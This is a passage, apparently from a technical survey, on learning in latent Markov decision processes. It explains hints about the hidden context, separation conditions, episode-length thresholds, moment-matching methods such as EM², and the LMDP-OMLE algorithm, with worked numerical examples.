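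1. It finds the model on the list, and the policy for that model, with the highest predicted reward.
2. It runs this policy for one episode and records what happens, including the hint if there is one.
3. It calculates the probability that each model gives to all the data so far, and removes any model whose log-probability is more than β below the best.

The margin β is the logarithm of K|Θ|/η, where |Θ| is the number of candidate models and η is the accepted risk of removing the true one.

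Suppose an agent has 1,000 pulls and two levers, and knows that the right lever wins with probability 0.6. The left lever wins with probability 0.75 under one model and 0.5 under the other. The agent starts with the left lever because its predicted reward is higher under the first model. If that model is correct, the agent loses nothing. If the second is correct, about half the pulls win, and the first model's log-likelihood falls behind the second's by an average of 0.144 per pull. The agent drops the first model when the gap reaches β, which is 10.6 for a 5% risk. This takes about 74 pulls and loses the agent about 7 wins before it switches to the right lever.

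OMLE reduces the amount of data needed but not the amount of computation. The list of candidates can be exponentially long, and the first step has to search every combination of candidate and policy.

For an agent that ignores the hint when choosing its actions, Kwon and colleagues prove that OMLE has a regret of at most order

(M^(3/2) H² / α) × √(SAK log(|Θ|/η) log K)

against the best policy that does the same. The bound has no exponential dependence on M. A hint that doesn't affect the agent's actions might as well arrive at the end of the episode, so it works like an unreliable form of later disclosure.

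Even an unreliable label is enough to separate the environments. In the case of two equally likely environments and a hint that is right with probability 0.75, let p₁ and p₂ be the left lever's payoff probabilities in the two environments. Among episodes with hint 1, the lever pays with frequency f₁ = 0.75p₁ + 0.25p₂. Among those with hint 2, it pays with frequency f₂ = 0.25p₁ + 0.75p₂. Solving for p₁ gives

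p₁ = 1.5f₁ − 0.5f₂.

If the hint is right with probability only 0.55, the formula becomes p₁ = 5.5f₁ − 4.5f₂. Errors in the frequencies then have a much larger effect, so the agent needs more data.

### Why using the hint slows learning

In the version where the first pull disables the other lever, an agent that ignores the hint earns 2.5 less per episode than one that uses it. But using the hint interferes with learning. If the agent always pulls left after hint 1 and right after hint 2, it observes f₁ for the left lever but never f₂, so it can't solve for p₁. To observe f₂, it also has to pull the left lever after hint 2, when it expects to earn less from it.

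Kwon and colleagues use this conflict to construct a hard example. In at least a quarter of episodes, the hint gives no useful information, and the best policy has to enter the code of a lock with M/4 steps. Finding the code from these episodes alone can take exponentially many attempts. In the remaining episodes, the hint strongly indicates an environment where a known action gives a high reward. These hints also slightly change the probabilities of the lock's environments, so the agent could use them to find the code. This would take on the order of A/(α²ε²) episodes, where ε is the extra reward from the code, but the agent would have to give up the high-reward action in each one.

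The agent can therefore explore at a constant loss per episode, or do without the code and lose about ε per episode. Leaving out factors of M, the two total losses are A/(α²ε²) and Kε. They are equal when ε = (A/(α²K))^(1/3), which gives a regret of order

(A/α²)^(1/3) K^(2/3).

The only alternative is to search for the code in the episodes with the useless hint, which gives regret of order √K multiplied by a factor exponential in M. The lower bound is the smaller of the two regrets. For a million episodes, K^(2/3) is 10,000 and √K is 1,000.

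An agent that gets a hint early can do at least as well as one that gets it late, since it can ignore the hint until the episode is over. Its regret grows faster with an early hint because it is measured against a higher benchmark.

Kwon and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves the K^(2/3) rate. It first explores with policies that ignore the hint, choosing those that lead to histories it still knows little about. When no such policy can teach it much more, it computes the best policy that uses the hint and follows it from then on. The exploration takes on the order of

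M⁸H⁴SA / (α⁶ε²)

episodes, apart from logarithmic factors and the logarithm of the number of candidate models. This is polynomial, but doubling the number of environments multiplies it by 256, and halving the strength of the hint multiplies it by 64.

The lower bound applies only to extremely weak hints, with α below 1/(256√M). For 100 environments, the threshold is 1/2,560. If there were only two environments, a hint of that strength would be right about 50.02% of the time. When α = 1, the hint identifies the environment, so the problem splits into M ordinary MDPs and regret of order √K is possible again. The theorem doesn't show which rate applies to hints of moderate strength, such as a nurse's impression that is right three times out of four.

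## When can the agent work out which environment it is in?

An agent that isn't told the context can often infer it from the results of its actions. It can then use the inferred context to choose actions for the rest of the episode, and afterwards to label everything it observed in that episode. How well this works depends on how much the environments differ and how long the episodes last.

### Three ways for environments to differ

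The strictest condition is strong separation, which requires any two environments to differ by at least δ for every state and action. The 0.75/0.25 levers meet it with δ = 0.5. But if the agent can also wait, and waiting has the same result in both environments, δ drops to zero even though the levers are just as informative as before.

Chen and colleagues therefore also define separation under a policy, which ignores actions that the policy never takes. Two environments are separated under a policy if, when the agent follows it from any starting state, the distributions of the histories they produce grow apart at a guaranteed rate as the histories get longer. The levers with a waiting option are separated under always pulling left, but not under always waiting. To show that every policy separates the environments, one only needs to check the deterministic memoryless policies, because memory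 doesn't help an agent avoid evidence.

The third condition, N-step decodability, requires that any sequence of N states, together with the actions between them, be possible in at most one environment. The agent can therefore identify its environment with certainty within N − 1 steps, wherever it starts. The always-or-never levers are 2-step decodable because a single pull reveals the environment. The 0.75/0.25 levers are not decodable for any N because both environments can produce every sequence of wins and losses.

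### How quickly the error falls

Suppose the agent knows the set of environments and their weights. After seeing W states, it names the environment with the highest belief. The probability that it is wrong depends on how much the environments overlap. For two distributions p and q, the overlap is

Σₓ √(p(x) q(x)).

It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no outcome in common. Statisticians call it the Bhattacharyya coefficient. For a strongly separated latent MDP, it leads to a bound in four steps:

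1. If two distributions are at least δ apart in total variation, their overlap is at most √(1 − δ²), which is at most exp(−δ²/2).
2. Overlaps multiply from one step to the next. The agent chooses its actions from what it has seen, so after the same history it is equally likely to take an action in either environment, and its choices cancel out. After W − 1 transitions, the histories of two environments overlap by at most exp(−δ²(W − 1)/2).
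3. Let Pₘ(h) be the probability of history h in environment m. The agent names the environment with the largest wₘPₘ(h). For any other environment j, wⱼPⱼ(h) is no larger, so it is at most √(wⱼPⱼ(h) × wₘPₘ(h)). Summing over histories shows that the total error is at most the sum, over all pairs of environments, of √(wⱼwₘ) times their overlap.
4. Over all pairs, the factors √(wⱼwₘ) add up to at most (M − 1)/2.

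The error is therefore at most (M − 1)/2 times exp(−δ²(W − 1)/2). Chen and colleagues state the simpler and slightly looser bound

M exp(−δ²(W − 1)/2).

With ten environments and δ = 0.2, the bound falls to 0.01 after 347 steps. Doubling δ to 0.4 reduces this to 88 steps, because the number of steps is proportional to 1/δ².

The bound is loose. After nine pulls of the 0.75/0.25 levers, it puts the probability of picking the wrong environment at no more than 0.65, but the actual probability is 0.049. The agent needs 19 pulls to bring that probability down to 0.01, but the bound guarantees this only after 43.

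All this assumes that the agent already knows how each environment behaves. An agent that is still learning needs to know which episodes came from each environment in order to estimate it, but it needs those estimates to sort the episodes.

### Sorting long episodes

If episodes are long enough, the learner can estimate a complete model from each one and compare the models. Brunskill and Li require any two environments to differ by more than a known gap Γ in at least one state-action pair. They measure this difference by listing each environment's next-state probabilities and average reward for that pair, then taking the Euclidean distance between the two lists.

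In each episode of the first phase, the agent visits every state-action pair often enough to estimate its list to within Γ/4. The estimates from two episodes then differ by more than Γ/2 at some state-action pair exactly when the episodes come from different environments, so the agent can group episodes by environment and pool the data in each group. This phase has to continue until every environment has appeared. If the rarest has probability p, about (1/p) log(M/η) episodes are enough, where η is the accepted risk of missing one.

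Each pair needs on the order of 1/Γ² visits, and reaching a given state takes up to D steps on average. An episode must therefore last on the order of

DSA/Γ²

steps, apart from logarithmic factors. With 50 states, 10 actions, D = 20 and Γ = 0.5, that is 40,000 steps.

Once the agent has its groups, it can recognise a new environment faster. It needs at most M(M − 1)/2 state-action pairs to tell every pair of environments apart, so it can identify the current one in about DM²/Γ² steps. In the second phase, the number of steps on which the agent acts badly no longer depends on the number of states or actions. Transferring data between tasks is also guaranteed never to make the algorithm much worse than learning each task from scratch.

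Brunskill and Li tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with three environments and 3,000 steps per episode. In each environment, a different corner gave a reward almost every time, and the other two corners under comparison never did. A square elsewhere gave a reward 60% of the time and revealed which environment the agent was in. During the first phase, which lasted 13 episodes, the agent collected less reward than an earlier Bayesian method by Wilson and colleagues, but it collected more over all 150 episodes. The Bayesian method did not explore deliberately, and the environments it learned were blends of the real ones.

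Hallak and colleagues also group whole episodes. They call their method "somewhat inefficient" because it gives an episode with little data the same weight as one with a lot.

Long episodes are hard to avoid when the environments differ in only a few places. *Adversarial Online Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs a case in which only the actions at a single state distinguish the environments, by a gap λ. After trying an action there, the agent may end up elsewhere and have to travel back before it can take another useful sample. A learner that first sorts episodes by environment and then exploits what it has learned has a regret of order DSA/λ², nearly all of it from the sorting. But a learner that ignores the distinguishing state can do little better than learn every episode separately.

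### Short episodes with a good starting model

Kwon and colleagues (2021) wanted to handle episodes too short to visit every state. Because the agent cannot observe a whole environment in one such episode, they require strong separation, so that every step provides evidence about which environment it is in, regardless of the state.

Their method modifies L-UCRL, which is given the context after each episode. The modified learner instead uses its current estimates to calculate its belief about the environment at the end of the episode, then splits the data in proportion. If the belief is 0.9 in environment 1 and 0.1 in environment 2, each visit in that episode counts as 0.9 of a visit for environment 1 and 0.1 for environment 2. The learner also mixes a tiny probability α into every prediction. Otherwise, it would rule out the true environment as soon as it saw an outcome it had not yet seen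 there.

This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard method that alternates between guessing hidden labels from a model and re-estimating the model from those guesses. Its weakness is that a bad model produces bad labels, which reinforce the model's errors. Suppose the learner starts with the same estimates for both environments in the 0.75/0.25 lever example. Its belief in each environment then stays at 0.5, so it assigns half of every episode to each, and both estimates settle at the average payoff of 0.5 however much data it collects.

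Kwon and colleagues prove that with a good enough starting model and long enough episodes, the learning regret is of the same order as if the learner were told the context. The conditions are severe, however. They measure separation by adding up absolute differences in probability, which gives twice the total variation distance. In the notation of their theorem, with δ₁ for that doubled distance, the starting estimates must be accurate to within

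δ₁² / (200 log(1/α)).

This is about 0.00026 for 50 states and a total variation distance of 0.4 (δ₁ = 0.8). A learner who was told the context would need well over ten million visits to each state-action pair in each environment to estimate a model that accurately, so a learner who starts with such a model has little left to learn.

Episodes must also last on the order of log²(1/α) log(N/η) / δ₁⁴ steps, where N is the total number of actions and η is the accepted risk of failure. This required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, which is an advantage over sorting long episodes.

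### Finding a starting model

Kwon and colleagues obtain a starting model from scratch by using a predictive state representation, which describes an environment entirely through predictions about what can be observed, such as the probability that an action will lead to a certain state and reward after a given history. The representation contains no hidden context, so the learner can estimate it without labels.

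1. The learner collects many short episodes and records how often each short history is followed by each short sequence of results. It extracts the predictive model from the resulting tables with linear algebra.
2. It runs some longer episodes. By the end of each, the history points almost entirely to one environment, so the model's predictions for a given state and action fall into M clusters.
3. It works out which cluster in one state belongs with which cluster in another, and assembles M complete environments.

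The first step requires that, in every state, no environment gives the short sequences the same probabilities as a weighted combination of the other environments. In the worst case, only sequences at least M steps long can meet this condition, and the number of short episodes grows exponentially with that length. The learner must also know an exploration policy that reaches every state near the end of an episode in every environment. The third step requires the states to be sufficiently connected, because otherwise the clusters in one part of the environment can't be linked to those in another.

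### What the simulations found

In the simulations with seven environments and 30 steps, inferring the context worked as well as being told it afterwards only when the learner had a good starting model. From random starts, expectation-maximisation got stuck in a local optimum, a wrong model that no small adjustment improves. Thirty steps is far fewer than the theorem requires, so the proof's conditions are much stricter than these random problems needed.

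A second set of runs varied the separation between environments and the episode length, always from a good starting point. When the environments were similar or the episodes short, the estimated probabilities approached the true ones slowly, but the policy kept improving at all levels of separation. Kwon and colleagues suggest that a good policy needs a model that predicts well overall, even if its parameters for individual environments are somewhat wrong.

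Finding the starting model was harder. On the smaller problems with three environments, the learner had a million short episodes and another 5,000 of 20, 40 or 80 steps for the clustering, and it still failed when the separation was too small. The more important cause was that similar environments have nearly identical tables of short results, so telling them apart with linear algebra takes far more short episodes. Longer episodes didn't fix this, though they could fix another cause of failure, beliefs that remained uncertain at the end.

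Kwon and colleagues did not know whether strong separation alone could make learning affordable.

### Learning without a starting model

Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that it can, if episodes are long enough. Their algorithm is a variant of OMLE, which keeps every candidate model that fits the data reasonably well. It needs no starting model and no condition on short sequences of results. In each episode, it does the following:

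1. It picks the model and policy with the highest predicted reward, considering only policies that would let the agent identify the environment within the first W steps with very high probability if that model were true.
2. It runs an exploratory version of this policy. Half the time, the agent follows the policy until step W and then switches to a policy that separates the environments. Otherwise, it follows the policy up to a random step, takes one random action and then switches.
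3. It adds the result to the data and discards models that no longer fit.

At the end, it returns one of the policies it has picked, chosen at random. In a strongly separated latent MDP, any policy can serve as the separating policy.

The learner can identify the environment from the last part of the episode, so it doesn't need the outside label that L-UCRL receives. Before step W, the agent is still unsure which environment it is in, so the learner can't yet assign observations to one. The later steps reveal the environment, and the learner can then use that knowledge to interpret the early steps. After step W, the agent knows the environment, so the learner can treat the rest of the episode as part of an ordinary MDP.

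An earlier theorem about POMDPs gave a bound for strongly separated latent MDPs, but the number of episodes it requires grows as A^W, with W about 2 log(2M)/δ². With ten actions, ten environments and δ = 0.4, A^W is 10³⁸. The exponential factor arises because a learner in a general POMDP may have to try random action sequences over the last W steps. Chen and colleagues avoid this factor by using the fact that the context never changes.

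Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the hidden-context optimum with high probability if episodes last at least

(10 log(MS/(εδ)) + C) / δ²

steps, where C is a constant and the total reward of an episode is at most 1. The table compares the episode lengths for ten environments, ten actions and a total variation distance of 0.4. It leaves out unspecified constants, and for Brunskill and Li also the logarithmic factor, so the growth from left to right is more meaningful than the individual figures.

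| Method | Steps with 50 states | Steps with 5,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Brunskill and Li, with D = 20 and Γ = 0.5 | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Kwon and colleagues, with ten million actions in total and η = 0.05 | 6,900 | 13,600 |
| Chen and colleagues, with ε = 0.05 | 630 | 920 |

The number of episodes is of order

M²S⁴A²H⁴/ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors. This is polynomial but enormous. With 50 states and 630 steps, the formula gives about 4 × 10²⁴ episodes, which is more than the 4 × 10¹⁹ in the lower bound for combination locks of the same size. The benefit appears as the number of environments grows. With 20 environments instead of ten, the formula for separated environments rises about fivefold, while the lower bound for locks rises to about 4 × 10³⁰.

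The algorithm also inherits OMLE's heavy computation, and Chen and colleagues did not test it in simulations.

### Why shorter episodes are not enough

Chen and colleagues also prove that episodes can't be much shorter. Any algorithm that learns all δ-strongly separated latent MDPs from polynomially many episodes needs episodes of at least order

log(M/ε)/δ².

This is about the time it takes to identify the environment with an error of ε.

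The proof starts with a combination lock, whose environments mostly behave alike, and adds an extra observation to every state. These observations make all the environments differ by at least δ at every step, as strong separation requires, but reveal almost nothing about the lock.

Four biased coins show how this is possible. Suppose two environments of a lock each come in two versions, and the agent sees flips of a different coin in each version. In the first environment, the coin has a 0.2 probability of heads in a quarter of cases and 0.6 in the rest. In the second, the probability is 0.4 in three quarters of cases and 0.8 in the rest.

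| | First lock environment | Second lock environment |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 0.2 (weight 1/4), 0.6 (weight 3/4) | 0.4 (weight 3/4), 0.8 (weight 1/4) |
| Chance of one head in one flip | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of two heads in two flips | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Chance of three heads in three flips | 0.164 | 0.176 |

If each version counts as an environment, there are now four, and any two are at least 0.2 apart at every step. But in an episode with two flips, the flips give no information about which lock environment the agent is in, and three flips give only a little. The lock environment is therefore as hard to identify as it was in the original lock.

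With more environments and more varied observations, the lock can stay hidden for longer. Chen and colleagues show that M environments can hide it for on the order of log M/δ² steps, with only a minute difference in the overall distribution. In shorter episodes, of order log M/δ up to further logarithmic factors, the extra observations can hide the lock perfectly, and learning then takes on the order of A^(H−2) episodes.

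A different construction shows why the threshold also depends on ε. The agent spends most of the episode gathering evidence about its environment, then reaches a gate that leads to the lock. The gate is less likely to open when the evidence points more strongly to the true environment. The opening probabilities exactly cancel the evidence, so an agent that gets through knows no more about its environment than it did at the start. The gate is less likely to open in longer episodes, but as long as it opens with probability well above ε, an agent that can't solve the lock loses more than ε on average.

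The upper and lower bounds on episode length nearly match. The upper bound also contains log S and log(1/δ), and the constant in the lower bound shrinks if the number of episodes may be a higher-degree polynomial. The lower bound applies only when δ is below a constant, about 0.034 in the proof, and when M is large and ε is small, so it doesn't show that ten environments at a distance of 0.4 need hundreds of steps.

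### The threshold for decodable environments

The threshold is much sharper for N-step decodable latent MDPs, where Chen and colleagues prove that polynomially many episodes are enough if each lasts at least 2N steps. The agent can use the first N steps to identify the environment and then act on it, and the learner can use the last N to label what happened before. By contrast, an earlier guarantee for general N-step decodable POMDPs grows as A^N.

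If episodes last only 2N − n steps, learning can require on the order of A^(n−1) episodes. In the hard example, the agent walks down a corridor, through a lock with n environments, and then down a second corridor. The states at the end of the second corridor identify the environment, so the problem is decodable, but the episode ends just before the agent reaches them.

With N = 20 and ten actions, episodes of 40 steps are long enough. With 30 steps, one problem with ten environments and 59 states takes at least on the order of a billion episodes. With 38 steps, the same lower bound is only about ten episodes, so falling a step or two short of the threshold does little harm.

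### What separation demands in practice

Strong separation is hard to satisfy. With ten environments, 50 states and ten actions, all 22,500 comparisons must show a difference of at least δ. The condition fails if even one action works the same way in two environments. For example, a robot that stands still gets the same result on wet and dry pavement, and a patient's type makes no difference to most routine measurements.

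Environments with the same transitions but different rewards can also meet the condition if the state records the last reward, but then the reward distribution for every action in every state must differ between environments. In the reward-only lock, a fair coin flip determines the reward for wrong actions in all environments, so δ is zero.

Longer episodes allow a weaker condition. Brunskill and Li require a difference in only one state-action pair, but the agent must be able to return there many times within an episode. This rules out tasks with moves the agent can't undo.

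The other way to identify the environment is to know a good test in advance. Chen and colleagues consider latent MDPs whose environments are separated under an optimal policy, though perhaps not under others. They assume that the learner knows a policy that separates the environments in every candidate model. Such a policy might be a doctor's standard series of tests, or a short driving routine that a robot uses to find out how slippery the ground is.

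The test must also make a mixture of environments look different from any single MDP. Suppose the test is one pull of a lever that gives a reward with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in the other. If the two environments are equally likely, the results look exactly like those from a single environment with a reward probability of 0.5, so the learner can't tell whether there are two environments. A number α measures how well the test distinguishes a mixture from a single MDP. The number of episodes needed then grows as 1/(α²ε⁴), so halving ε multiplies it by 16 instead of 4.

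The theorem doesn't require the test to be safe. It limits the number of training episodes but not the harm done in them, and the algorithm also takes random actions along the way. This is acceptable in a simulator, but with patients or vehicles, both the test and the random actions would have to be harmless in every environment the learner might be in.

Identifying the environment does not guarantee a high reward. Suppose one of two levers always gives a reward, the other never does, and the first pull disables the lever that was not pulled. The agent learns from that pull which lever is good, but it can no longer switch levers.

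## Can an agent learn to act well without identifying the environment?

To choose well, an agent has to predict the results of its actions from what it has seen so far in the episode. It can often do this without knowing which environment it is in. With the 0.75/0.25 levers, for example, a learner can discover from records of two-pull episodes that staying after a win and switching after a loss works best. This is enough to play two pulls optimally, although no single episode shows for certain which environment it came from.

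A trajectory is the full record of an episode's states, actions and rewards. If a model gives the right probability to every trajectory under every policy, it also gives the right average total reward for every policy, so the best policy in the model is the best one in reality. This holds even if the environments in the model are not the true ones. If the predicted distribution of trajectories is only within total variation distance x of the true one, and each of the episode's H steps gives a reward between 0 and 1, the predicted average total reward is off by at most Hx.

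Long episodes have too many possible trajectories for a learner to estimate the probability of each one separately. The methods in this section instead measure how often a few events occur together within an episode, and work out the other probabilities from that.

### How many flips distinguish two mixtures of coins

Suppose each episode consists of drawing one of two coins at random and flipping it repeatedly. In the first version, the coins have heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and are equally likely to be drawn. In the second, the coins have heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.275 and are drawn with probabilities 0.36 and 0.64, respectively. In both versions, the probability of heads on one flip is 0.5, and the probability of two heads in two flips is 0.34. But the probability of three heads in three flips is 0.260 in the first version and about 0.276 in the second.

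If episodes have only two flips, both versions give the same probabilities for the outcomes, so no amount of data can show which version is true, and the agent doesn't need to know. The difference matters if there is a third step, on which the agent can either flip for a reward of 1 on a head or take a guaranteed reward of 0.79. After two heads, the probability of a third is 0.260/0.34 = 0.765 in the first version and 0.811 in the second, so the agent should take the guaranteed reward in the first version and flip in the second. With three-step episodes, the agent can also find out which version is true by observing third flips.

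The probability of k heads in k flips is the k-th moment of the mixture. The first 2M − 1 moments always determine a mixture of M coins, so a mixture of two coins needs three flips and a mixture of five needs nine. To see why, consider two mixtures of M coins, which contain at most 2M different biases between them. For any one of these biases, there is a polynomial of degree at most 2M − 1 that equals 1 at that bias and 0 at all the others. The average of this polynomial over a mixture is the weight of that bias, and it depends only on the first 2M − 1 moments. If these moments match, the two mixtures give every bias the same weight and are therefore identical.

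### Shared transitions, different rewards

In a reward-mixing MDP, the environments share the same transitions and starting states and differ only in their rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues, 2021) gave the first efficient learning algorithm for two equally likely environments of this kind, without requiring them to be separated.

Their algorithm relies on correlations. Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the probabilities that a state-action pair x pays 1 in each environment, and let p(x) be their average. If the agent visits both x and y in an episode, then

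P(both pay) − p(x)p(y) = g(x)g(y), where g(x) = (p₁(x) − p₂(x))/2.

With the 0.75/0.25 levers, each lever's average probability of paying is 0.5. Two left pulls both win with probability 0.3125, so g(left)² = 0.3125 − 0.25 = 0.0625 and g(left) is 0.25 or −0.25. This means the left lever must pay with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in the other. A left pull and a right pull both win with probability 0.1875, so g(left)g(right) = −0.0625 and the right lever's probabilities are reversed.

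In a larger MDP, the agent may be unable to visit two particular state-action pairs in the same episode. It then can't measure the correlation between their rewards and may never recover the true reward probabilities. The unmeasured correlation can't affect any policy's reward, because no policy can visit both pairs in one episode.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. The agent explores an enlarged MDP whose state also records up to two state-action pairs that the agent has marked in the current episode. A bonus for rarely sampled combinations directs the exploration, which stops when no policy can collect much more of it.
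2. The learner uses linear programming to find a model whose correlations fit the measurements.
3. A planning oracle returns a policy for this model.

The number of episodes is on the order of S²A² times a polynomial in H and 1/ε. The paper also proves that some problems need on the order of S²A²/ε² episodes, so the dependence on S and A is the best possible.

### From two reward models to any number

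In 2022, Kwon and colleagues extended the method to any fixed number M of environments with any weights. Their algorithm, EM² (short for "estimate and match moments"), measures how often rewards at up to d state-action pairs occur together in an episode, where d is the smaller of 2M − 1 and the episode length H. It samples each combination of pairs roughly in proportion to the highest probability that any policy has of visiting all of them in one episode. It then searches for a reward-mixing MDP that fits the measurements and computes a policy for that MDP.

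One set of measurements is provably enough for every policy. Suppose each reward has Z possible values, and two models agree on all these joint probabilities to within x. Then the trajectory probabilities of any history-dependent policy differ between the two models by at most (4HZ)^d x in total. The proof is by induction on the total number of environments in the two models, which is 2M, so the limit of 2M − 1 appears again.

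The number of episodes is of order

(SA)^d / ε²,

times a polynomial in d, H and Z raised to the power d, and logarithmic factors. With ten states and two actions, (SA)^d is 8,000 for two environments, 3.2 million for three and 1.28 billion for four.

For two equally likely environments, the exponent falls from 3 to 2 because the first two moments determine the third. For the even mixture of coins, the third moment is 3 × 0.5 × 0.34 − 2 × 0.5³ = 0.26, so a third flip gives no new information about the set of coins to a learner that knows the weights are equal. The uneven mixture has the same first two moments but a different third moment.

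The 2022 paper also improves the dependence on accuracy from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε². The 2021 proof partly relied on recovering the true reward probabilities, which takes more data than acting well. Suppose two levers give a reward with probability 0.5 + g and 0.5 − g, and the environments swap these probabilities. The correlation that reveals g is g², so detecting it takes on the order of 1/g⁴ episodes, or 100 million for g = 0.01. But in a two-pull episode, an agent that misses the correlation and guesses loses only 2g² on average, or 0.0002 here. To keep this loss below ε, the learner needs to detect the correlation only when g² is at least about ε/2, which takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes.

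An agent needs fewer moments when the reward probabilities are simple. If every probability is a multiple of 1/P, combinations of about 2P log M state-action pairs are enough. The four-environment lock whose environments differ only in their rewards uses the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1, so P is 2. Hiding a longer code requires more finely tuned probabilities.

With more than two environments, however, searching for a matching model may take time exponential in SA. Kwon and colleagues left this problem to later work.

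### Bandits with many actions and short episodes

A latent bandit is a reward-mixing MDP with one state, so EM² works for it too, but the number of episodes can grow as A^(2M−1). This is a problem for a website with 1,000 articles, five types of reader and visits of only three clicks. *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* keeps the dependence on A polynomial, with a degree that doesn't grow with M.

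The method uses the fact that, with M environments, the payoffs of the actions can't vary in more than M independent ways. Suppose there are two types of reader. Article 1 interests the first type with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. For article 2 these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, and for article 3 they are both 0.5. Article 3's probabilities are the average of the other two articles', so the learner can calculate article 3's correlation with any article from theirs.

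The learner first takes random actions on the first two steps of many episodes. The correlations between the payoffs on these two steps show the M ways in which payoffs vary. The learner then picks a core set of at most 4M log log M + 16 action-reward pairs, from which it can reconstruct the rest with only a moderate increase in error. It measures higher moments only within this core set. For five types of reader, the core set has at most 25 pairs, so a three-step visit has about 16,000 combinations to measure instead of a billion.

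Apart from the polynomial in A, the number of episodes for visits shorter than 2M − 1 steps is of order

H²(2MZ²)^H / ε².

In the website example, where the only rewards are click and no click, (2MZ²)^H is 40³ = 64,000. For longer episodes, the bound grows as 1/ε^(4M−2), because the proof again works by recovering the environments. With two environments and ε = 0.1, this factor is a million, while the corresponding factor for EM² is 100. EM² can therefore have the better guarantee when there are few actions and episodes are long.

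The paper's experiments replace moment matching with expectation-maximisation, which needs far less data than the theorem suggests. On random problems with seven environments and 50 actions, the method learned good policies from 100,000 episodes. L-UCRL also did well when linear algebra supplied its starting model, but linear algebra alone did much worse. The payoffs varied in only about four independent ways, too few for linear algebra alone to separate seven environments. In problems with five environments, the learned policies came close to one calculated from the true model as the number of episodes grew. All of these policies used the Q-MDP heuristic for planning, so the experiments don't show how close the policies came to the hidden-context optimum.

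### When the transitions differ too

If the environments also have different transitions, reaching a state is evidence about the environment. Suppose a robot can reach a square by a steep path, which it can usually climb only on dry days, or by a flat road, which works in any weather. Each route produces a different mixture of dry and wet days, so the correlations the robot measures after reaching the square depend on the route it took, and a single table of moments can't cover both routes.

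In 2024, Kwon and colleagues overcame this problem with an algorithm called LMDP-OMLE. Like other versions of OMLE, it keeps every candidate model that fits the data reasonably well. They started from off-policy evaluation, which means evaluating one policy using data collected with another.

In an ordinary MDP, the answer depends on how often the exploring policy visits the state-action pairs that the target policy visits. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over all pairs and steps, of the target policy's probability of being at a pair on a given step to the exploring policy's. If the target policy is at some pair with probability 0.2 and the exploring policy with probability 0.01, the coefficient is at least 20. The higher the coefficient, the more accurate the model has to be on the exploring policy's data.

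Single visits are not enough in a latent MDP. Suppose the exploring policy pulls each of two levers once per episode, in random order. It tries both levers on both steps in every environment, so the coefficient is at most 2 for any target policy. The data show that each lever pays half the time and that both pay with probability 0.1875. Two different models fit, each with two equally likely environments:

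| | Left lever pays in environments 1 and 2 | Right lever pays in environments 1 and 2 | Second left pull wins after a first left win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Model B | 0.625 and 0.375 | 0 and 1 | 0.531 |

More data of the same kind can't distinguish them, because the agent never pulls the same lever twice in an episode. Kwon and colleagues give a counterexample with three environments.

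Their coverage coefficient for latent MDPs is therefore defined over up to 2M − 1 steps of the same episode together. For each environment, it uses the ratio between the two policies' probabilities of producing a given combination of states, actions, rewards and next states at those steps. The coefficient is the largest such ratio over all environments, steps and combinations. Nobody can measure it because the environment is hidden, but only the proof uses it, not the algorithm. The limit is 2M − 1 steps because the proof compares two models with M environments each and eliminates at least one environment at every chosen step.

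### Exploring in segments

The agent collects data on such combinations using segmented policies, which divide the episode at up to 2M − 1 checkpoints and switch from one policy to another at each. At a checkpoint, the agent either takes a random action or follows its current policy. With two environments and ten steps, there are 1,160 ways to place the checkpoints and choose which get a random action, and the agent has to try them all for each sequence of policies.

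The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It searches the surviving models for two that predict clearly different trajectories for some memoryless policy. If it finds none, it stops and returns the best history-dependent policy for any surviving model.
2. It adds this memoryless policy to its collection and runs the segmented policies that include it.
3. It discards models that no longer fit the data.

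The algorithm returns a policy that uses memory, but it tests the models only on memoryless policies. In the lever example, this can work because how often each outcome occurs under the four fixed sequences of two pulls (left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right) determines how well any two-pull policy will do. For example, a policy that starts on the left, stays after a win and switches after a loss gets two wins exactly as often as left-left does, and a loss followed by a win exactly as often as left-right does.

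In larger problems, the agent also has to reach the right states. Each environment is an ordinary MDP, so for any state in it, some memoryless policy reaches that state at least as reliably as any history-dependent policy. The agent can join memoryless policies at checkpoints to cover whatever a history-dependent policy might do.

The tests on memoryless policies have to be extremely accurate, however. If two models agree to within x on all memoryless policies, the proof guarantees agreement on history-dependent policies only to within

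M(2H²MSA)^(2M−1) x.

For two environments, ten states, two actions and ten steps, the factor in front of x is about 10¹².

The search eventually runs out of policies for which the models' predictions differ. If a new policy reached nothing much more often than the earlier ones, the existing data would already cover it, and the surviving models, which all fit those data, would make similar predictions about it. Kwon and colleagues prove that each new policy at least doubles the algorithm's highest probability so far of getting from one state to another between two given steps in some environment. A probability that starts at one in a million can double at most 19 times before it would exceed 1. The proof tracks on the order of MS²H such probabilities, or 2,000 in the example, so the number of rounds is of order MS²H log(MSAH/ε). To handle probabilities that start at zero, the proof uses a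 slightly altered model in which every transition is possible.

### What "tractable" means here

LMDP-OMLE finds a policy within ε of the hidden-context optimum, with high probability, after a number of episodes of order

(M⁴S⁶A⁴H⁷ log(MSAH/ε))^(2M−1) × M⁴H² log(J|Θ|/η) / ε²,

where J is the number of rounds, |Θ| the number of candidate models and η the accepted risk of failure. The theorem assumes bounded rewards with finitely many values and episodes longer than 2M steps, but no separation, starting model or disclosure of the context. For a fixed number of environments, the bound is polynomial in everything else.

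The polynomial is very large. In the example with two environments, M⁴S⁶A⁴H⁷ is 2.56 × 10¹⁵, and its cube is about 1.7 × 10⁴⁶, before including the logarithms and the remaining factors. With three environments, the same part of the formula is about 4 × 10⁸⁰. Doubling the episode length in the two-environment case multiplies the bound by more than eight million.

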